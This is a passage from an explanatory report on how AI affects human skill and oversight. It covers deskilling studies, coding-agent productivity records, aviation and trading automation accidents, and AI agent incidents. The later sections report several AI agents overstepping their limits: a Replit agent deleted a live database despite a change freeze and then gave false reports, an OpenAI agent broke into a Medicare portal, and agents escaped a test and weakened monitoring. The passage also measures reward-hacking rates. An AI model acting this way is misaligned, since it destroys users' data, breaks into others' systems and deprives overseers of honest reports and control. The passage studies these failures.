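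The study is better evidence about how the work changed. Staff stopped exploring alternatives in routine cases because the AI's plan was good enough, and this did not show up in the hospital's figures on speed and quality. Some people found ways to keep practising. One person made at least one plan a week without AI. Members of one team bet a coffee on who could come closest to predicting the software's proposal before they ran it. The betting took little time and made people form their own judgement first.

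### Students who finished sooner and learned less

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied data from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They had far more data but could not see which students were using AI. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but they have to solve a graph problem by moving points and lines on the screen. If chatbots changed how students worked, the time spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared.

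Over eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less freedom to use AI. These averages do not show how many students were copying. The college figure would be the same if students spent 27% less time on every word problem or if they finished about one in three of them in a fifth of the usual time.

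To check whether students had just become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a related test that places students in college mathematics courses. Students' time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but did not fall when they were supervised.

The researchers measured learning with randomly assigned test questions. Under supervision, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, the share would drop to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the share for the same question to about 74%.

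Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make students do worse under supervision and better without it, but the two changes could have different causes. Students using AI during unsupervised tests would explain the rise but not the fall. A decline in reading ability, for example, might have caused the fall by making word problems harder without affecting graph problems as much. The supervised result also rests on only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Data for the supervised test begin in mid-2020, so all its pre-ChatGPT data come from during the pandemic or soon after it.

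The study times and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether students who rushed their practice did worse later. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, the study times are strong evidence that students changed how they practised, and the lower scores fit the Turkish trial, in which students who practised with an open chatbot did worse on an exam without it. If AI is the cause, this is mostly never-skilling, because many of these students were learning the material for the first time.

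### Why one tool might teach and another might not

The call-centre and Polish results can both be right because the two tools did different parts of the job. The chat assistant suggested replies like those a good colleague might write. Workers decided whether to send each suggestion and saw how the customer reacted, so they could use the same approach when the assistant was down. The colonoscopy detector marked spots on the screen where doctors should look. This didn't teach them how to search the next patient's bowel, and it gave them a reason to search less carefully themselves.

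The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors partly fit this explanation. They found more polyps while the detector was on and then returned to roughly their earlier level, so the detector may have helped them spot polyps without improving their own ability to do so. But they did not fall below their earlier level, whereas the Polish doctors apparently did.

Showing people good work is not enough to build their skill if they can use it without thinking about it. Staff could approve the complete plan that the radiation software displayed, and students could copy a chatbot's answer even when it showed every step of the solution. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that practice relying on AI was associated with smaller skill gains for competitive programmers who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it as a complement.

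Differences in experience could explain the contrast equally well. The support workers who gained most were new to the job and had a lot to learn, while the Polish doctors risked losing skills they had built up over decades. The quality of the best support workers' work also fell slightly once they had the assistant, even though it showed them good practice.

A trial could separate these explanations by varying both the tool and the experience of its users. Researchers could randomly assign new and experienced doctors to three groups. The first would use a detector that marks growths during the examination. The second would examine the patient without AI, then watch a recording in which the AI points out growths they missed and areas they didn't inspect, while there was still time to look again. The third would work without AI. All the doctors would perform some colonoscopies without AI before,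 during and for several months after the trial, and the researchers would record withdrawal times and eye movements.

If the kind of tool matters most, doctors who watch the recordings should get better at unassisted colonoscopies, whatever their experience, and those with live marks should not. If experience matters most, new doctors should improve with either tool, and experienced doctors with neither. A decline that appeared only while doctors were using live marks on other days, and disappeared once the detector was removed, would suggest a habit of waiting for the AI rather than a loss of skill. To detect a fall as large as the Polish one, each group would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, and more to allow for differences between doctors.

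A call centre could run a similar test more cheaply by switching off its assistant for randomly chosen workers for an hour at a time. Unlike the accidental outages, this would produce comparable chats with and without the assistant. The call centre would also have to record whether each customer's problem was solved.

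## Company records and workers' own reports

When an insurer gives its assessors an AI agent, its software logs every claim the agent handles, and the assessors can describe how their work has changed. The logs cover many people over many months but contain only what the software counts. An assessor knows whether she read a letter before signing it, but probably not how long she would have taken to write it herself. Most published records come from programming, where software logs nearly every step from first draft to release.

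### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studies the spread at Microsoft of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typing instructions in a text window. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the study measures what the agents added to that.

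The main comparison follows engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026. A statistical model predicted how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the output of engineers who never used one. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%), with no clear sign of the gain fading. The researchers also reran the analysis as if the rollout had started in October 2025 and found no gain, so the adopters' output was not already rising above the prediction. This check cannot rule out that some adopters started busier projects in January.

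A second analysis compares different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. Some of that difference may come from days off. Suppose an engineer uses an agent and merges one pull request every working day, but the agent doesn't increase her output. She merges five in a full week and three in a week with two days' leave, so the extra two days of agent use seem to raise her output by 67%. The analysis adjusts for public holidays but not for individual leave, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association.

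The researchers also collected 609 survey replies from people who had attended an internal event about agents. One developer doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively as seniors. In the logs, however, junior engineers' output rose more than mid-level engineers' output. The developer could still be right, because a count of merged pull requests does not measure how good the code was or whether a junior understood it. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the two agents.

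### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. They had a year and no limit on AI spending. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

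Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target. It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with other developers' output in the same months. They estimated that AI raised output by about 12% at first and about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once and could have come from AI or from something else. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either figure.

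People do not seem to have responded to the target by splitting one change into several, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. This fits a conjecture in *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) that AI speeds up work on new code but helps little on mature code, or even slows people down. It would help explain why the experienced developers in METR's study were slower with AI.

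Before a change joins the shared code, a colleague normally reviews it. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. If the company had 100 pull requests in a month of early 2025, the percentages in the study imply roughly these numbers:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
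| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. Most of the additional changes were approved without comment or got no human review. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

When a reviewer approves a change without reading it, AI has displaced the reviewer's judgement. It is impossible to tell from the records how often this happened, because reviewers may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully, and half of all changes were already approved without comment in early 2025. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out faults that take longer to appear.

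The time AI saves on a software project depends on how long people spend checking its code. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a project, checking it takes 20%, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, takes 50%. AI then cuts the writing time to zero, but people have more unfamiliar code to check, so checking grows to 35% of the original total. The project now takes 85% of the time it used to, a saving of 15%. If people kept checking at 20%, the saving would be 30%. A manager with an output target therefore has a reason to accept less thorough checking, which would not show up in a count of merged pull requests.

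### More complex code

Checking also takes longer when the code is harder to follow. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied public software projects in which agents had started to submit pull requests, mostly in mid-2025. They compared 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI, and 117 that already used AI code editors, with similar projects without agents. One of their measures was cognitive complexity, a score that rises as a reader has more branches and nested conditions to track.

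| Average change after agents arrived | Projects new to AI | Projects already using AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved to the project | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Automatic warnings about code quality | +18% | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the projects that already used AI editors, only the rise in code complexity is statistically significant. Their code seems to have become harder to read, and they don't seem to have produced it any faster.

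The agents probably did not cause the whole rise. In the same group, complexity was already increasing two months before the first pull request from an agent. The study also included only projects with at least ten such pull requests, so it left out projects that tried an agent and soon gave up. A higher complexity score also doesn't prove that people struggle with the code. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain.

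### Two rewrites led by one engineer

The strongest cases of amplification are two large rewrites that the engineers say they could not have justified without AI. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves, and their mistakes kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes.

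In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in AI use. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. The realistic alternative to using AI was to leave Bun in Zig.

Sumner first spent three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tested the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for reasons it might be wrong. Sumner watched the output, and when a fault recurred he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, some copies began writing long comments to excuse makeshift solutions, so he told the reviewing copies to reject any solution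 that needed a paragraph of justification.

In terms of the bicycle model, Claude did nearly all the implementation, while Sumner used his judgement to decide that the rewrite was worth trying, how to go about it and when the result was good enough to merge.

The project was also unusually easy to check. Bun's tests did not depend on Zig, so the same tests, with about a million separate checks, could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. They did not catch everything, and Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One involved a safety check that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust, but Rust leaves it, and any code inside it, out of the released program.

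Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Anthropic's coding agent and found that it contained a version of Bun newer than any public release.

The rewrite's effect on skill is less clear. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun by hand, and he kept the translation close to the original partly so that his team could still maintain it. An engineer who joins now will have to learn the program from code that Claude wrote. A team that could maintain it only with the same model would have been in trouble in June, when US export controls made that model unavailable, as Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

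GitHub's engineers rewrote the software behind the Copilot agent gradually, releasing new versions as they went. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes the rewrite as unaffordable before agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI fees. GitHub advertised it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Toub drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects it to other programs.

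Nobody read all of the new code. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read it once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which works out at an average of over 6,000 lines each. With changes that large, people can apply their judgement to the design, the tests and the decision to release, but not to every line.

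Unlike the two rewrites, a project at OpenAI had no old program to define the right answer. Three engineers directing the company's Codex agent started from an empty repository and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. That is about 100 per engineer a month, more than twice the rate at the company that ordered its output doubled, though the OpenAI engineers did not have to fit new code to old code.

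### How much people still steer

These projects are not typical, even of AI companies. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes an October report from Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That category could include both an engineer who rewrote half of the agent's code and one who typed a single instruction, so the figure does not show how often a person's judgement made a difference.

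Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). The two statements may refer to different periods or different kinds of help. Faster coding could also have little effect on a laboratory's progress if researchers mostly wait for computing power or experimental results.

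### Papers that their authors may not understand

In mathematics, a person can now produce a correct result they cannot explain. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organising committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

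Authors may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can damage their reputations. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video requirement tests understanding separately from the correctness of the result, much as the supervisor does by asking the claims assessor to explain ten of her decisions. But an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, which is harder to do when the supervisor chooses the decisions and can ask a second question. A short live interview would be a better test, though with 1,665 papers it would take a lot of the reviewers' time.

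### What workers know about their own work

METR's 2026 survey asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work, so they could give less weight to tasks they would not have bothered to do by hand. But to answer, they had to imagine the same months without AI and estimate the value of their work in both cases. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged even how much time AI had saved them.

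One senior engineer at Microsoft described why the time AI saves is hard to judge. A coding task often took five to ten prompts to clarify what was wanted, and several more to deal with errors. Each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, during which the engineer reviewed other people's work or went to meetings. The clarifications alone could therefore take 50 to 150 minutes but very little of the engineer's attention, so the time saved depends on which of the two is counted.

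People can report their habits more reliably than they can estimate AI's effects, because they don't have to imagine a world without AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many described shifting from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

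This does not show that trust in AI makes people careless, because they may trust it most on routine tasks, where little thought is needed and the AI is usually right. The survey also could not measure how good the checking was, since workers cannot report errors they missed.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. ("Vibe coding" means accepting an AI's code without reading it.) The nine observed developers who were working in a field they knew all carefully reviewed every change the AI agent made. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour but did not necessarily read the code. In the survey, developers said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

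The developers probably took more care than usual because a researcher was watching. Huang and colleagues also recruited the survey group from people active in AI-related projects, and only 6% of those invited replied. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar work is more informative because the same conditions applied to both. It suggests that developers check code closely when they have the skill to judge it. If so, developers who lost that skill or never acquired it would also check less.

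These developers could be checking their agents' code as carefully as they say, even though almost a third of changes in the company records got no human review. Those records count reviews by a second person and don't measure how carefully an author reads an agent's code before submitting it.

Workers are also the best source on whether a piece of work feels like their own. He and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance weakened developers' sense of ownership of their code and their understanding of it. Ownership matters because people may take less care of code they regard as someone else's. Developers can be wrong about how well they understand their code, though, and a test can show this.

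*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a small study of students and academic staff, shows how large that error can be. In the final round, 47.8% of participants solved the hardest problem, which was to find the best plan under several constraints. The share who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. Only 23 people took part in that round, and only those who had used ChatGPT were asked whether they believed their answer was correct, so the two percentages may describe somewhat different groups.

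Clinicians who fear losing skill can observe only some of what they fear. The cancer specialist who now compares fewer treatment plans can report that change accurately, but he cannot tell from his own experience whether he would miss more faults in an unusual case. Clinicians who are not worried may also have lost skill, since the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists surprised even one of the researchers who measured it.

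Fear of losing skills can also affect how much skill people lose, because worried staff may deliberately work without AI. If the most worried clinicians practise most, they may lose the least skill, and a survey that ranked clinicians by worry could be wrong about who had lost the most.

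## Incident reports of automation acting against its users' intent

Bainbridge expected an operator's lost skill to matter most when control fails. Accident and incident reports describe those failures, while trials and company records mostly describe ordinary days. Some of the reports also show whether a more skilled person would have kept control.

### Four routes to loss of control

If an insurer lets an AI agent settle claims under an assessor's supervision, the assessor could lose control of the agent in any of these ways.

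| Route | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The company tells the agent to settle claims quickly but forgets to mention fraud checks, so it skips them | Fuller instructions, tested on unusual cases |
| Misreading | The assessor thinks the agent is drafting payments, but it is sending them | A clearer display, or better training |
| Speed | The assessor notices a wrong payment, but the agent makes hundreds more before she can stop it | Pauses, spending limits, reversible payments |
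| Overstepping | The agent has no access to a customer's medical file, so it uses a doctor's password to finish the claim | Barriers that the agent cannot get past |

One accident can involve several of these failures. Omission and overstepping are easy to confuse, but only overstepping breaks a limit. An agent that uses someone else's password has overstepped, even if nobody stated the rule against it. Skipping a check that nobody mentioned is an omission, because the agent still followed its instructions.

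The assessor's skill helps most against misreading and least against speed. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 30 steps in the minute she needs to read one, so she reads about 3% of them. Even if she learned to read three times as fast, she would still miss 90%. She can keep up only if the agent waits for her. If one step in 30 is hard to undo, and the agent pauses for her approval before each of those, she can read all the hard-to-undo steps, but the agent works at half its former speed.

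### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts how the speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected after the captain had left two copilots in charge. The flight controls also switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. He needed to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft hit the water less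 than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later the warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the reading and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly took the correct action and lowered the nose, the speed became readable and the warning started again. The captain came back about a minute and a half into the emergency and did not identify the stall either.

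This was a case of misreading, because the aircraft responded to the pilot's movements throughout but the crew never understood what it was doing. More skill would probably have saved them, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice in the same type of aircraft and landed safely. The copilots' lack of skill was partly never-skilling rather than deskilling. The investigators found that they had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, or for flying by hand there. The pilots who set off stall warnings in the Boeing 747 simulator may have had the same gap in their training.

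Better equipment would have helped regardless of the crew's skill. Airbus and Air France already knew the speed probes were deficient, and replacement had begun two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Air France 447 disengaged and left the pilots to fly, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX it worked against the pilots. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the plane's nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* notes that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

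On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS lowered the nose, the captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

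MCAS acted against the pilots' intent mainly because its rule for responding to a high nose made no provision for a faulty sensor. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) quotes Indonesia's investigators, who wrote that the system's design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control". The pilots could hardly have known what MCAS was doing because their manuals did not describe it, and nobody had told them how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned.

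Two other flights help show how much pilot skill could have done. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that MCAS used and flew on to Jakarta, so a more skilled or luckier crew could probably have saved Flight 610. But in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew, who by then had Boeing's instructions, also switched off the motor and could not recover. Their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand, and 157 people died.

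As a lasting remedy, Boeing announced changes to MCAS. The software would act only if both sensors agreed, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The pilot's judgement about where the nose should point would therefore prevail over the software's. The Indonesian report also criticised the airline's maintenance and its pilots, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in it.

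### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the program was supposed to send small orders until it had bought 1,000, and then stop.

In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new code for this program. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician failed to copy the code to one of the servers and that no colleague checked. The old code on that server had once contained a feature that stopped it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the feature and never tested whether the old code still worked without it.

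On the morning of 1 August, that server began sending orders continuously. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million, which brought it close to bankruptcy. Over the 45 minutes, that loss averages about $10 million a minute.

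The fault began as an omission, but the system's speed made it a disaster. A clerk who bought too many shares by hand might have made a few dozen wrong trades before a colleague noticed. Even the Knight staff who ran the system could not find the cause in time. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began sending unwanted orders too.

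More skill during the incident might have ended it in under 45 minutes, but care beforehand would have helped more. A second technician could have compared the servers in a few minutes. An automatic limit that halted trading once Knight owned too many shares would have worked as fast as the fault did. In announcing the $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) faulted Knight for lacking adequate safeguards of this kind. Wiener worried about machines that act faster than their supervisors can respond. The practical remedy is often another automatic system, and people have to decide in advance when it should activate.

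### Agents that went beyond their permission

The programs at Boeing and Knight followed fixed rules. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can also do something its user has explicitly forbidden.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It also produced false reports, fake user data and a message that the deleted records could not be recovered.

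The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback, which returns a project and its database to an earlier state. Lemkin seemed at first to believe the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as Vanlightly recounts.

SFist (2025) quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when it deleted the data. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will generate something plausible, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

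Replit's agent overstepped when it deleted the database, since the user had explicitly told it to freeze changes. But the freeze was only a typed instruction, and the agent could still delete the database. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

Skill would have helped Lemkin before and after the deletion, but not during the moment it took. An experienced database engineer would probably have kept an experimental agent away from live records, and would have looked for a backup before believing that none existed. But Replit sells its agent partly to people who have never learned to program, and they depend on it both to do the work and to explain what went wrong.

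In the Australian case, no user was watching. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

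OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip inbox at the agency responsible for Medicare, and staff found the message the next afternoon. The office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard nine days after the email. Albanese then made the breach public and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports.

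OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for that and for the response. The models again overstepped their assignment. A human researcher given the same assignment would know without being told that it did not include breaking into a government computer.

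More skill at reading medical statistics would have made no difference, and more skilled supervisors would have made little difference because there was too much to supervise. Reviewing a billion runs at one minute each would take one person about 1,900 years without a break. OpenAI needed barriers between the agent and other people's computers, and automatic monitoring that raised an alarm within minutes. Monitoring can also fail, and OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

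### How often agents cheat in tests

To find out how often agents behave like this, researchers have to run them many times on the same tasks and count. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The table shows some of the results for 20 models, including those that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the bottom of the ranking.

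| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. This is closer to what went wrong in Lemkin's project than to a break-in.

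The average doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, however, is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

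An agent's setting can affect whether it cheats as much as its underlying model does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including kinds of agent that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a large team.

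Somebody also has to recognise the cheating, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a dependable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but they might find others.

### What incident reports leave out

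None of these tests gives the failure rate in ordinary use, and incident reports seldom include the total number of uses needed to calculate it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from programmers' bug reports and online forums. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The severe share may be too high for agents in general, because someone who loses a database is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent renamed the wrong file. The website also describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

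Without knowing the total number of times agents are used, it is hard to tell whether they are becoming safer. If reports double in a year while use grows fivefold, the reported rate of incidents falls by 60%. But the true rate may have risen if people have stopped reporting small failures because they expect them.

Whether an incident becomes public depends on who knows about it and what they have to lose. Lemkin's deleted database became famous because he posted about it while it was happening. The Medicare breach stayed unknown for weeks, even inside OpenAI, until the company searched its records. A developer that never searches has nothing to disclose, so the company with the most published incidents may simply have looked the hardest. Governments also have their own reasons for choosing when to disclose, and the released messages show Australian officials worrying that OpenAI might announce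 the breach before they were ready.

According to Faisal, other OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed this on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. An attack on a victim with weaker security staff might never have become public.

Hindsight is a problem even in the most careful reports. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's losses, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty program. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not normally read them when they arrived, but they look like a clear warning to anyone who knows what followed. To judge whether a more attentive employee would have acted, an investigator would need to know how many similar emails had arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong.

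Judgements about skill in these cases need the same caution. People who say the Air France copilots needed only to lower the nose already know why the aircraft fell. A fairer test puts other pilots in a simulator with the same readings and alarms, without telling them what is about to happen. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash came close to an unplanned version of this test, but it involved only one crew, and they had an extra pilot.

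### The reply from air safety

Accident reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevented. Defenders of automation can point to the safety record of flying as a whole. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, they estimated one death for every 13.7 million boardings, a risk about 39 times lower.

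Automation does not account for all of the improvement in safety, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and pilot training improved in the same decades. Airbus's accident statistics provide more specific evidence. They show fewer fatal losses of control per flight in jets whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits than in the previous generation of jets. Airbus sells such aircraft, and newer jets are better in other ways too, but one would expect fewer accidents of this kind if the limits work.

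Air France 447 was one of these jets, and it stalled after the computers had stopped enforcing the limits. After such a crash, an engineer might want speed sensors that never fail, so that the protection stays on. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to give pilots more practice for when it goes off. Airlines can do both. The fall in deaths is a strong reason to keep the automation, but it does not show that pilots' skills no longer matter, because crews still flew these aircraft and took over when the automation failed.

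The record is also a weak guide to AI agents. An autopilot does much the same job on every flight, and a regulator approves it before it carries passengers. Investigators publish what they learn from a fatal crash, and airlines know how many flights ended safely. An AI agent, by contrast, may get a new kind of task every hour, and the company that built it may be the only one able to count its failures.
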